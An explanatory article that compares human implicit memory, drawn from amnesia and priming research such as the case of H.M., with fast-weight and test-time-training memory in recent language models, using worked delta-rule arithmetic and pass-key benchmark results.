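# Human implicit memory as a model for AI memory that shapes behavior but cannot be reported

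## Human memory with and without recollection, and where an AI model keeps its past

Implicit memory is a lasting effect of experience on performance that does not require recalling the experience. Someone who learned to type years ago hits the right keys without recalling the lessons, and may not be able to say where the letter B is until a finger moves toward it. Explicit memory is memory of facts and events that a person can deliberately recall and state, such as what they ate for dinner last night. Psychologists also call implicit memory nondeclarative memory and explicit memory declarative memory.

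The distinction has become relevant to AI because some recent language models store what they have just read in a form that changes their later output but cannot be read back by the model as text. People have a roughly similar kind of memory, and psychologists have spent decades studying what people can and cannot say about it.

### Direct and indirect tests

Schacter, Chiu and Ochsner (1993), in *Implicit Memory*, define explicit memory as the intentional or conscious recollection of earlier experiences. They define implicit memory as a change in performance that comes from an earlier experience, on a task that does not require people to recollect that experience (and they may be unable to). They stress that "implicit memory" describes one way the past can affect what someone does and does not name a place in the brain. This makes the term useful for a comparison with machines, since a description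 of performance can also apply to a computer program.

Each kind of memory suits a different kind of test. In a direct test, people are asked to recall or recognize a past experience, as when a friend asks which film you saw on Friday. In an indirect test, people do a task, and the tester measures whether the experience changed their performance. For example, a driving examiner can see whether lessons had any effect by watching a learner park, without asking about the lessons. Laboratory tasks include completing a fragment of a word, choosing which of two things one prefers, and reading inverted text.

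The same materials can test memory with or without recollection, depending only on the instructions. *Memory and Brain Systems* (Squire, 2009) describes experiments in which people saw words such as MOTEL and later got the stem MOT as a cue. Healthy people did better than patients with amnesia when told to use the stem to help remember a recent word, but the patients did just as well when told to give the first word that came to mind.

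An indirect test does not always measure implicit memory. A healthy volunteer may notice that the stems match the earlier list and start recalling words on purpose, and the test then measures explicit memory. Schacter and colleagues treat this as a persistent risk of the method, and it will be a risk with AI models as well.

### The patient H.M.

Much of the evidence for separating the two kinds of memory began with one man, Henry Molaison (1926–2008), whom the research literature calls H.M. As Squire (2009), in *The Legacy of Patient H.M. for Neuroscience*, recounts, he had seizures from the age of ten, and by 27 he could neither work nor lead a normal life. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of his temporal lobes, the regions of the brain behind the temples. Scoville operated on both sides because recordings of H.M.'s brain activity showed no single point where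 the seizures started, according to *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.*

The operation controlled H.M.'s epilepsy but left him with anterograde amnesia, a severe loss of the ability to form new explicit memories. The psychologist Brenda Milner examined him and found that he forgot daily events almost as fast as they happened. He apologized for forgetting the names of people he had just met. He told the researchers that "every day is alone in itself" and that his state was like waking from a dream.

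The surgery left his intelligence and perception intact, and he could hold a conversation. He remembered his childhood, and he recognized people who had become famous before the surgery at least as well as others his age did. He could keep a three-digit number in mind for 15 minutes by rehearsing it, but once his attention moved elsewhere, he forgot the whole episode.

*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Human Memory Since H.M.* (Squire and Wixted, 2011) describes an experiment that shows where H.M.'s memory failed. Participants heard a string of digits and tried to repeat it, and each time they succeeded, the next string was one digit longer. Healthy people eventually managed 20 digits by hearing the same string repeatedly. H.M. repeated six digits at the first attempt but never managed seven, even after 25 hearings. He failed as soon as the material was more than he could hold in mind at once,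 so the passage of time was not the main trouble.

He could also learn to draw while watching his hand in a mirror, though he didn't remember practicing. That result gave researchers their first hint that there is more than one kind of memory.

H.M.'s case alone could not show which brain structures mattered for memory, because Scoville's operation removed most of the amygdala, nearly all of the entorhinal cortex and about the front half of the hippocampal region. A later patient, R.B., had damage only within the hippocampus and a milder impairment. Squire and Wixted conclude from this that hippocampal damage is enough to impair memory and that damage to the neighboring cortex makes the loss much worse. H.M.'s amnesia was also not total, since he picked up some new knowledge over the years.

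### Squire's taxonomy and its critics

The neuroscientist Larry Squire combined these findings into the classification that most textbooks now use. It separates memory for facts and events from a mixed group of other abilities, and it links each to a part of the brain.

| Kind of memory | Example | Brain region |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and events (explicit) | Knowing a capital city, recalling a wedding | Medial temporal lobe: the hippocampus and the cortex next to it |
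| Habits and skills (implicit) | Riding a bicycle | Striatum |
| Conditioned reflexes (implicit) | Blinking at a tone that has often come before a puff of air | Cerebellum |
| Learned fear (implicit) | Alarm at a sound that once came before a shock | Amygdala |
| Priming (implicit) | Naming a picture faster the second time | Neocortex |

Priming, in the last row, is a change in how a person processes or produces an item because of an earlier encounter with it or something related. The evidence is firmer for some rows than for others. Squire regards the conditioned eyeblink as the most successful case of locating a memory trace in a vertebrate brain. For fear, he says, researchers have found it hard to establish with certainty that the essential change occurs in the amygdala itself. As a qualification to the first row, the medial temporal lobe forms explicit memories and supports them for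 a time, but over the years they come to depend on the neocortex, which would explain why H.M. still remembered his childhood.

Researchers filled in the implicit side of the table gradually. They first treated motor skill as the one exception to amnesia, then found that amnesic patients could also learn perceptual skills, such as reading mirror-reversed words, and later added priming and habit learning. Eventually, Squire and Wixted write, one could ask what these abilities had in common apart from not being declarative, and researchers adopted "nondeclarative" as an umbrella term. Squire and Wixted do offer one positive feature, which is that a habit or preference is a disposition and is neither true nor false, whereas an explicit memory represents the world and is one or the other.

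Some critics doubt that implicit memory is a set of systems. *The Role of Implicit Memory* contrasts Squire's and Schacter's view, that the brain has several memory systems, with that of Paul Reber, who in 2013 called implicit memory "a universal principle of plasticity throughout the brain." On Reber's view, implicit memory arises wherever brain circuits change with use. The disagreement affects how much of the human case could carry over to a machine. More could carry over on Reber's view, because many computers have connections that change with use, though none has a striatum.

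### Where a language model keeps its past

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The program writes an answer by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. The calculation runs through a network of simple units connected by weights, which are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. Large models have billions of weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the predictions.

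A model of this kind can keep traces of past experience in four places.

The simplest place to keep an AI model's past is in text. An application can save notes from one conversation ("the user is vegetarian") and add them to the model's input at the start of the next. The model then reads them as it reads any other text. People with amnesia can use a notebook in much the same way.

The attention cache is the separate stored record of each earlier token that a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, consults when it produces the next one. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, set out how it works. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers, or vectors: a key, under which it will store something; a value, which is what it stores; and a query, which it uses to look things up. It adds the key and the value to the cache.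 Then it compares the current query with every key in the cache, turns the scores into shares that add up to one, and takes the average of the values weighted by those shares. In symbols, the output at step $t$ is

$$y_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,\tau}\, v_\tau$$

where $v_\tau$ is the value for token number $\tau$ and $\alpha_{t,\tau}$ is its share. The cache grows with every token, and the work of searching it grows too. Practical systems therefore set a maximum length, the context window, and discard whatever falls outside it.

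Slow weights are the model's connection strengths, set by training and the same for every user and conversation. They hold what the model learned from its training text, but not as documents it could open. Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that learning in slow weights resembles human implicit memory because it is gradual and driven by error, and because the weights then determine the next word automatically.

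Fast weights are connection strengths that change in response to input while the model runs. Irie and Gershman describe them as a grid of numbers that serves as short-term memory. A second network, whose weights are fixed after training, controls how each new token changes the grid. Unlike the cache, the grid does not grow, because every token changes the same numbers and none is stored as a separate entry.

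Only the notes are text that the model can reread. The attention cache consists of vectors, but because it has an entry for each token, the model can often find an earlier passage and copy it word for word. Slow and fast weights have no list of entries to look through, but they can still help answer questions. For example, a query can retrieve a value stored in fast weights.

A model cannot normally read its own weights, but it can if someone gives them to it as data. A team led by Jiajun Fan did this in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026). According to Faisal's *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (2026), the researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter model its own weights, its graded answers and the ability to run itself. The model edited the weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems that were new to it. But a model that examines its weights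 this way is more like a patient studying her own brain scan than like someone remembering.

Fast weights are already in ordinary use. Most layers of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, an open-weight model from February 2026, use Gated Delta Networks, a form of linear attention. Linear attention belongs to the family of designs that Irie and Gershman cover. According to its model card, the 27-billion-parameter version has three such layers for every layer of full attention, or 48 of its 64 layers. The model therefore has both fast weights and an attention cache. If it correctly reports something it read a minute ago, the report alone does not show which of the two stores supplied it.

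### Content, source and influence

Being able to report a memory can mean three things: being able to state what one learned (content access), where it came from (source access), or that it is affecting the present response (influence access).

People often have one kind of access without the others. Squire notes that patients with frontal lobe damage may remember a fact they learned recently but forget when and where they learned it, so they have content access without source access. Most healthy people are in the same position with most of what they know about geography. People can also have content and source access without influence access. Squire imagines a child who is knocked down by a large dog. As an adult, she may remember the event and also have a lasting fear of dogs, which she experiences as part of her personality rather than as a memory. If she describes the event accurately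 but attributes her fear to being a nervous person, she lacks access to the memory's influence. The reverse also happens. A man who feels uneasy in a certain stairwell may suspect that something in his past is the cause without knowing what it was.

The same questions apply to a model. Suppose a user mentions early in a long session that a supplier delivered late, and the model later ranks that supplier last. The model may or may not be able to report the late delivery, identify the user rather than its training as the source, and report that the lateness lowered the ranking. Getting one of these right doesn't guarantee getting the others right. The last is especially hard to check, because a model that can report the late delivery could infer that it affected the ranking, as any observer could.

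This comparison concerns function and reportability, and does not assume that models are conscious. Psychologists usually define explicit memory by conscious recollection, a criterion that cannot simply be applied to a machine. But Winkielman and Schooler (2011) describe conscious mental content partly by what a person can do with it: report it, use it to control behavior intentionally, and combine it flexibly with other information. An experimenter can test a model for counterparts of these abilities without settling whether it experiences anything.

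Fast weights change what a model does but hold no record that the model can read. They resemble a human skill or habit in this way, but there are reasons to doubt that the human case predicts what such a model can and cannot report. H.M. could not report his practice because a surgeon had removed tissue that forms explicit memories, whereas a model with fast weights has had no comparable part removed. The timescales also differ. Human implicit memory can last for years, while fast weights serve as short-term memory, which H.M. kept and could talk about.

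## How fast weights store an experience and give it back

Fast weights change as a model reads its input, and the model has no list of what went into them. Both facts follow from how the model writes to and reads from these weights, and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

### The additive rule

In the simplest design, every entry in the grid of fast weights, or matrix $W$, is zero when a text begins. The model multiplies each number in a token's value $v$ by each number in its key $k$, which produces a grid of the same size as $W$, and adds that grid to $W$:

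$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

To read, it multiplies the matrix by the token's query $q$:

$$y_t = W_t q_t$$

Irie and Gershman trace this additive rule to work that Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1992.

If $W$ holds only one pair, reading returns the value multiplied by the dot product of the key and the query, which measures how well they match. If both have length one, the dot product is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A query identical to the key therefore returns the whole value, an unrelated query returns nothing, and a query that partly matches returns a weaker copy.

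When two keys are similar, a query with one also retrieves part of the value stored under the other. For example, $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ both have length one, and their dot product is 0.6. After the model has written both pairs, the query $k_1$ returns $v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$. If $v_1 = 10$ and $v_2 = 5$, the matrix is $(13, 4)$. The query $k_1$ then returns 13 instead of 10, and the query $k_2$ returns 11 instead of 5.

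The attention cache stores the two pairs separately. The query $k_1$ matches the two keys with scores of 1 and 0.6, which the model turns into shares of about 60% and 40%, so the answer is about 8. This answer is also a blend, but the model can reduce the blending by using a longer query. A query ten times as long gives scores of 10 and 6, shares of 98% and 2%, and an answer of 9.9. The additive matrix returns 130 for the same query, which is its earlier blend multiplied by ten.

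Softmax, the step that turns scores into shares, causes this difference. Irie and Gershman show that a transformer without softmax computes exactly the same outputs as additive fast weights. Its cache would still grow with every token, but it would be no more useful than a fixed-size matrix.

In a long text, keys have to overlap. A layer usually has several matrices working in parallel, each called a head. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* describes a head that holds 16,384 running sums, in 128 rows of 128. At most 128 keys can all be at right angles to one another in such a head, so after 128 tokens some values come back mixed with others. Engineers accept this blending because the head does the same amount of work at token one million as at token ten.

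### The delta rule

The delta rule reduces the blending by checking what is already there. Before it writes, the model looks up what the matrix currently returns for the new key, and then it writes only the difference:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + b\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top$$

The number $b$ sets the strength of the correction, and the model computes a new value for each token. The rule dates from 1960, when Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff used it to train simple networks.

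With $b = 1$ and the same two pairs, the model first writes 10 under $k_1$, and the matrix is $(10, 0)$. It then looks up $k_2$ and gets 6. The new value is 5, so it writes a correction of −1 under $k_2$, and the matrix becomes $(9.4, -0.8)$. The query $k_2$ now returns exactly 5. The query $k_1$ returns 9.4, or in general $0.64\,v_1 + 0.6\,v_2$.

| | Answer to $k_1$ | Answer to $k_2$ |
|---|---|---|
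| Value the model stored | 10 | 5 |
| Additive rule | 13 | 11 |
| Delta rule, $b = 1$ | 9.4 | 5 |
| Attention cache, query ten times as long | 9.9 | 5.1 |

The newest value comes back exactly, but the older one comes back as 9.4 instead of 10, and nothing in the matrix shows that it was altered. Writing the same pairs in reverse order leaves $(10, 4)$, so the order of events affects the weights even though the weights hold no record of it.

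Recent models add forgetting. Before each write, Gated DeltaNet, the design in Qwen3.5, multiplies the whole matrix by a number below one, which the model computes from its input. If the number stayed at 0.99, a trace would shrink to 37% of its strength after 100 tokens. Kimi Delta Attention, from the company Moonshot, uses a separate number for each row, so some content can fade while other content stays. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that, in a direct comparison using models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, switching from Gated DeltaNet to Kimi Delta Attention raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points.

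### Why the source gets lost

Under the additive rule, writing the value 2 once under a key adds $2k^\top$ to the matrix, and so does writing the value 1 twice under the same key, since $k^\top + k^\top = 2k^\top$. Every query therefore returns the same result in both cases. If the values stood for how strongly customers complained about a product, one furious customer and two mildly annoyed ones would leave the same trace.

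The delta rule loses different information. With $b = 1$ and a key of length one, writing the same value again under the same key changes nothing, because the difference is already zero. Writing 2 and then 1 leaves the same weights as writing only 1. The weights could therefore be the same whether a customer corrected her address or gave the right one from the start. Forgetting adds another ambiguity, since a strong trace that has faded can equal a weak new one.

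In all these cases the model has lost what it would need for source access, but it may still have content access, because the key returns something close to the right value.

To keep the source of an experience, the model would have to store it, for example by adding a tag to the key or the value. The tag would be a few numbers that stand for a time or a context, such as "the user, third message". If the tag is in the value, a query about a supplier could return "late" together with "the user, third message". Putting it in the key would let a query for the third message return what the user wrote there. Even a crude tag helps, such as an extra 1 in every value. The matrix then also counts the writes, so writing 2 once leaves $(2, 1)$ and writing 1 twice leaves $(2, 2)$.

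Tags take up room, and tags for different events have to be distinct enough not to blend. But trained models may already store some of them. By the time a token reaches a fast-weight layer, earlier layers have usually mixed in information about the words around it, so its key and value could reflect who was speaking. That depends on whether including this information helped the model predict text during training. Time may be harder to tag than speaker in some models. Raschka notes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has no positional embeddings, the numbers that many transformers use to mark each token's place, so any time tag in that model would have to come from another part of the computation.

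### Writing by gradient descent

Test-time training means updating some of a model's weights by gradient steps on the input it is currently reading. The designer picks a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The gradient is the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and the model takes a small step the opposite way:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1})$$

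Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the loss is half the squared distance between $v$ and $Wk$, its gradient is $-(v - Wk)k^\top$, and the step is the delta rule with $b = \eta$. Test-time training generalizes the delta rule by letting $W$ be the weights of a network with several layers and by letting the loss measure something other than the match between keys and values.

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) update the weights using the same loss that trained the model, which measures how badly it predicted the next token. They explain their method, TTT-E2E, with a toy model that has no attention and so can predict a token only from the one before it. The toy model predicts the second token from the first, then adjusts its weights based on the actual second token. When it predicts the third token, its only input is the second, but its weights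 now carry a trace of the first.

The full design keeps attention but limits it to a sliding window of about the last 8,000 tokens. The model updates its weights after every batch of about 1,000 tokens. The window must be at least as long as a batch because the weights don't yet hold any information about the tokens in an unfinished batch.

A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes one token at a time. TTT-E2E updates only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. It leaves the attention layers fixed because updating them as well made training unstable. In a model with 24 blocks, updating one or three was not enough to keep pace with full attention as texts got longer. Updating six was enough, and updating twelve was hardly better. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to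 protect what the model learned in training.

How much a fast update can achieve depends heavily on the starting weights, which are set by slow training. Tandon and colleagues trained them by meta-learning, which prepares weights to be good at learning. They let the model update itself on each training text as if reading it for the first time, averaged its prediction loss along the way, and then adjusted the starting weights to lower that average. In the toy model, updates from ordinary starting weights improved predictions only slightly, while updates from meta-learned weights brought them almost to the level of full attention.

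Suppose a name appears at token 5,000 of a long report. Until about token 13,000, the attention layers can look it up directly. After that, the model depends on how the update changed the MLPs and on whatever information later tokens carried forward. In tests, it predicted long texts well but recalled isolated details poorly. The same thing happens to text the model writes. Once it has produced a full batch of its own tokens, it takes a gradient step on them as it would on a user's text, with no label marking them as its own.

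Titans, a family of models from Google, also trains a small network while reading, but its loss measures how far the network's output for a key is from the actual value. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) calls the gradient of this loss "surprise", because it is large when the output is far from the value. An important passage may follow a surprising moment without being very surprising itself, so each update also includes a fading share of earlier updates. A separate number, computed from the input, sets how much of the old memory to erase at each step, from nothing to everything. To retrieve a memory, the model passes a query through the network without changing the weights. The designers tried three ways of connecting this memory to attention. In one, the retrieved vectors go in front of the current passage, and attention treats them as extra tokens. The largest version had 760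 million parameters. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, reports that the lack of published code and several vague design choices made the results hard to reproduce.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea from one fast memory to a chain of MLPs that update at different intervals. The MLPs that update more frequently adapt quickly but also forget quickly. Slower ones keep information longer, so they may still hold something that new text has overwritten in a faster one. The paper's model, Hope, combines this chain with a version of Titans that also changes how it writes to its memory. In most designs, the weights that compute keys and values stay fixed after training. In Hope, they are fast weights too, as are the weights that set the step size and the rate of forgetting. Only the weights that compute queries stay fixed. As a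 result, Hope may compute different keys for the same word at the start and end of a document.

"Store" and "retrieve" may be the wrong words for some of these systems. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, tested networks that train on keys and values as they read. If such a network worked by looking things up, reversing each update should have ruined it, because it would get worse at returning the right value for a key. But when they retrained a language model with the updates reversed, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell slightly from 16.43 to 16.19. Using the key in place of the query gave 16.18. More update steps made the network better at matching keys to values but made the model's predictions worse.

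Liu and colleagues explain these results by proving that such a network amounts to a trained form of linear attention, the family that includes additive fast weights. The layer still sums products of vectors, and the weights around it could learn to cancel a reversed sign when the model was retrained. The network may therefore still carry information forward from earlier text, but its answer to a query need not be a copy of any value it was given. The experiments did not include TTT-E2E, whose updated layers have no keys or values.

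### When reading is equivalent to a change of weights

An ordinary transformer keeps its weights fixed while it reads, but Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that it behaves the same as if reading had changed them.

Their proof concerns what happens inside a block. Call $a$ the vector that the attention layer passes to the MLP for the current token when there is no earlier text. With earlier text, the layer passes on a different vector, $a + d$. The MLP starts by multiplying what it receives by a weight matrix $W$, so with earlier text it computes $W(a + d)$. Now delete the earlier text and change the weights instead, to

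$$W' = W + \frac{(Wd)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $a$ gives $Wa + Wd$, which equals $W(a + d)$, so everything computed after that point is also the same. The term added to $W$ is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, called a rank-one matrix, and has the same form as a single write under the additive rule. It is also the smallest change to the weights that produces this match. Dherin and colleagues checked the result in a ten-layer transformer, where the outputs of the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in a text and to more realistic blocks.

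The algebra is simple, because a change in a matrix's input can always be rewritten as a change in the matrix itself. Dherin and colleagues stress that the computer never carries out this update. The update also depends on the current token, so it differs for each new token. The researchers tried replacing these updates with a single fixed one for a given context, which worked approximately in a one-layer model doing simple regression.

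Even so, the proof shows that a model that consults a text can produce the same outputs as a model with altered weights and no text. Someone who sees only the outputs cannot tell which model produced them, so asking whether the weights changed does not separate reading from learning.

The two kinds of model still differ in what they keep. A transformer with a full attention cache keeps an entry for each earlier token and can search those entries again for each question. A fast-weight layer has to write its matrix before the question arrives, and must use the same matrix for every question.

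### What a model cannot inspect

A model cannot inspect its fast weights, in the sense that it gets only the answers to the queries it forms. It has no operation that lists the keys, counts the writes or prints the matrix. But each answer enters the computation that produces the model's next word, so the model can still report things stored in the weights. For example, when asked which supplier was late, it may form a query close to the key for that delivery, and may then name the right supplier.

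The attention cache has no listing operation either, but a sharp enough query can pick out one of its entries.

In principle, enough queries would reveal a whole matrix. In the worked example, the query $(1, 0)$ returns 9.4 and the query $(0, 1)$ returns −0.8, which are the matrix's only two entries. A head whose matrix has 128 columns would need 128 such queries. But the model's fixed weights compute each query from the token being processed, and nothing in ordinary training would lead the model to make these queries systematically and write down the results.

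Engineers can read every number in a fast-weight matrix, save the matrix and load it later, or move it to another model. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) describes copying one model's fast-weight state into a second model, with a fixed correction for each head, so that the second model can continue from a text it never processed.

However, even an engineer with full access to the numbers cannot recover a lost source. Like the model, she cannot determine from $2k^\top$ whether it came from one event or two, and she can find out only by checking a log of what the model read.

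### Released models, and when they lose their fast weights

Several large released models now use delta-rule layers. Moonshot tested Kimi Delta Attention in Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-parameter model, in October 2025, then built Kimi K3 on the same design. Kimi (2026) describes K3 as having 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens. Raschka counts 69 delta-rule layers among K3's 93 layers, and found that Moonshot kept all 69 in K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. In *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 34 such layers in a model from another company, Z.ai.

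| Model | Date | Delta-rule layers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27-billion-parameter version | February 2026 | 48 of 64 | Gated DeltaNet |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 69 of 93 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 2026 | 34 of 45 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 69 of 93 | Kimi Delta Attention |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | November 2026 | 3 in every 4 | Kimi Delta Attention |

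All of these models also have attention layers, about one for every three other layers. Unlike TTT-E2E and Titans, none of them trains a deeper network as it reads. Tandon and colleagues tested TTT-E2E only in models of up to 3 billion parameters. On texts of 8,000 tokens, training was 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary transformer.

A delta-rule layer normally starts each new text with an empty matrix, while TTT-E2E returns to its meta-learned starting weights. In both cases, what the model learned from one text is gone when it starts an unrelated one. *Nested Learning* says that knowledge from test-time training in general does not persist once the context is removed.

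In a chat, the model usually receives each new message together with the whole conversation so far. The server can process all of it again or load a saved copy of the state from the previous turn. Kimi loads the saved copy when it can, and charges $0.30 per million tokens for input it has already processed, against $3.00 for new input. It reports that more than 90% of the input in coding work comes from saved copies. The numbers in a fast-weight matrix can therefore outlast a single request, though Kimi doesn't say in its announcement when it deletes them. A saved copy helps only when a new request begins with exactly the same text, so it doesn't carry one conversation into another. For a model like this to remember a user from last month, someone must have saved notes or trained the model further.

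## Priming: performance that improves without recall

Amnesic patients did badly when testers asked them what they had seen earlier. But they were better at naming a half-drawn picture if they had seen that picture before, even if they had no memory of seeing it. This improvement is an example of priming.

### Fragmented pictures and words

*New Method of Testing Long-term Retention with Special Reference to Amnesic Patients* (Warrington and Weiskrantz, 1968) drew on a puzzle that the psychologist Eugene Gollin published in 1960. A tester shows a drawing with most of its lines missing, then slightly more complete versions until the person can name the object. According to Macmillan's textbook illustration *Gollin Figure Test*, most people need several versions the first time and fewer on a later test. This makes the puzzle an indirect test of memory.

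Warrington and Weiskrantz (1968) showed amnesic patients incomplete pictures and words on successive days. The patients learned to identify them from less and less complete versions, although they did not remember the earlier sessions. In *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968) reported some perceptual learning in H.M., who also retained some of what he had learned about very simple mazes.

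Improvement without recall is not always as large as it is in healthy people. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* describes a 67-year-old professor with profound anterograde amnesia who took Gollin's test over several sessions. He improved each time and showed no explicit memory of the pictures, but he started very low and never reached the level of healthy people.

In *Amnesic syndrome* (1970), Warrington and Weiskrantz had patients with amnesia and people without it read a list of words. The participants then tried to recall the list, to pick out its words from among new ones, or to name the words from fragments or first letters. The patients did much worse than the others at recall and recognition, but about as well with the fragments and first letters. Warrington and Weiskrantz took this to mean that the patients had stored the words but had trouble retrieving them. When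 other laboratories tried similar cues, patients sometimes performed normally and sometimes were impaired.

### The same letters with different instructions

Graf, Squire and Mandler (1984), in *The Information That Amnesic Patients Do Not Forget*, found that differences in instructions probably explained the mixed results. In their experiments, people read a list of words such as MOTEL and later saw three-letter stems such as MOT. Amnesic patients did worse than healthy people when told to recall the list, but not when told to give the first word that came to mind. Each stem could begin at least ten common words, so someone who had not read the list would produce the listed word only about one time in ten.

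A patient's score was normal or impaired depending on one sentence in the experimenter's instructions, so two laboratories that used the same letters but explained the task differently could easily have gotten different results.

The materials are also unlikely to explain the result. If MOTEL had been too forgettable, or the stem too weak a cue, the patients should have done badly under both instructions. This design is a useful comparison for studies of AI models, where the two tests usually differ in more than the instructions.

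### What priming depends on

Priming depends partly on whether the test presents an item in the same form in which people first encountered it. Reading a word helps people complete its written stem more than hearing it does. Thinking about a word's meaning greatly improves later recall but adds little to stem completion.

Priming in amnesic patients can match priming in healthy people quite exactly. In *Intact and long-lasting repetition priming in amnesia* (1992), both groups named pictures as fast as they could, and later named the same pictures mixed with new ones. In both groups, part of the gain in speed depended on highly specific visual information, and part on something more conceptual. Someone who has named one drawing of a dog would therefore name that drawing faster than a different drawing of a dog, but would have some advantage with both.

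How long priming lasts depends on the task. In the experiments of Graf, Squire and Mandler, stem completion fell to the level of guessing after about two hours, at the same rate in amnesic patients and healthy people. The gain in picture naming was fully intact in amnesic patients seven days after they had seen each picture once, although their recognition of the same pictures was severely impaired.

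Priming can also occur with unfamiliar items. In *Nonverbal priming in amnesia* (1992), people studied line figures they had never seen before and later tried to draw figures that appeared only briefly. Patients and healthy people both reproduced more of the studied figures than of new ones, by a similar margin. But some tasks seem to need existing knowledge. In *Impaired word-stem completion priming but intact perceptual identification priming with novel words*, Postle and Corkin (1998) tested H.M. with words that had entered English after his operation. He showed normal priming when he had to read a briefly flashed word, but impaired priming when he had to complete a stem, probably because a stem can only bring to mind a word already in one's vocabulary, and these words were not in his. Similarly, over three sessions of completing sentences, the professor relearned idioms he had once known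 but picked up no new phrases.

Repetition gives healthy people an extra benefit that amnesic patients may lack. Schnyer, Dobbins and colleagues (2006), in *Rapid response learning in amnesia*, showed people pictures of common objects and asked them a question about size, such as whether the object was bigger than a shoebox. Healthy people got faster after judging an object once, and faster still after judging it three times. The researchers then reversed the question, so every earlier "yes" became a "no". Priming shrank in both cases, and the advantage of three judgments over one disappeared. Most of the extra speed had apparently come from learning the answer, and the rest from seeing the object more easily.

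Amnesic patients gained no more from several judgments than from one. Schnyer and colleagues conclude that learning the answer quickly depends on the medial temporal lobes. The result suggests that "priming" in healthy people can involve more than one process, and that amnesia removes one of them. Repetition can still help people with amnesia, since the professor and the patients of 1968 improved over several sessions.

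### Better prediction without recall in TTT-E2E

The closest measured case in fast weights comes from Tandon and colleagues, whose TTT-E2E takes a gradient step on each batch of text it reads. Their roughly indirect test has the model predict the next token of a book, as in training, and measures its loss. Their roughly direct test has it produce a pass-key, a number hidden somewhere in a long, irrelevant text.

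TTT-E2E did badly on the direct test. Tandon and colleagues compared models with 3 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on texts of 128,000 tokens. One had full attention. Another had the same 8,000-token sliding window as TTT-E2E but did not update its weights.

| Length of text (tokens) | Share inside the window | Pass-keys found: window only | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
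| 16,000 | 50% | 50% | 46% | 100% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 26% | 24% | 100% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 13% | 13% | 100% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 7% | 6% | 99% |

If a number is hidden at a random place in a text, a model that can find only what is in its window should succeed about as often as the number falls inside the window. Both windowed models succeeded at roughly that rate. TTT-E2E did no better than the other model, even though it had taken more than a hundred gradient steps by the end of the longest text and the other had taken none.

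A harder test, which hid a number in more natural text, gave similar results. The two windowed models had identical scores from 16,000 tokens upward, falling to 5% at 128,000 tokens, where full attention scored 86%. When the hidden item was a long string of letters and digits, TTT-E2E found it 3% of the time at 128,000 tokens, compared with 64% for full attention.

At predicting text, by contrast, TTT-E2E did better than full attention. It had the lowest loss in the comparison on texts of 128,000 tokens, and the model with only a window had the highest.

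That last result is easy to overinterpret, because TTT-E2E's lead over full attention comes mostly from the early part of a text. The lead is already there in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model has updated anything, so the fast weights hold no trace of the text yet. Tandon and colleagues' explanation is that TTT-E2E's starting weights only have to suit the current batch, since later updates will adapt them to what follows, while fixed weights have to suit every part of the text.

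Predictions at the end of the text are better evidence of memory. There, TTT-E2E does slightly better than full attention, although it can look up only the last 8,000 tokens and full attention can look up all 128,000. A model with the same 8,000-token window but no weight updates does much worse. The updated weights must therefore be supplying useful information from text that is no longer in the window.

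Judging by the scores on both tests, the fast weights seem to have improved prediction while adding almost no verbatim recall. Tandon and colleagues did not examine the weights for traces of the pass-keys, and such traces could exist but be too weak to produce the right digits.

### How far the comparison with priming goes

Priming experiments compare particular items. People name pictures they have seen before and pictures they have not, and the difference in performance is the priming effect. TTT-E2E's better performance with almost no recall looks a lot like priming in amnesia, but its loss is an average over every token, with no comparison between seen and unseen items.

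Suppose the model is reading a novel set on a whaling ship. After a few chapters, its weights may have changed to make nautical words, short sentences and an old-fashioned style more likely. It would then predict "harpoon" better even if the word had never appeared. Experience would have improved its performance, but this effect is not memory for an item and does not require full recall of the novel's details.

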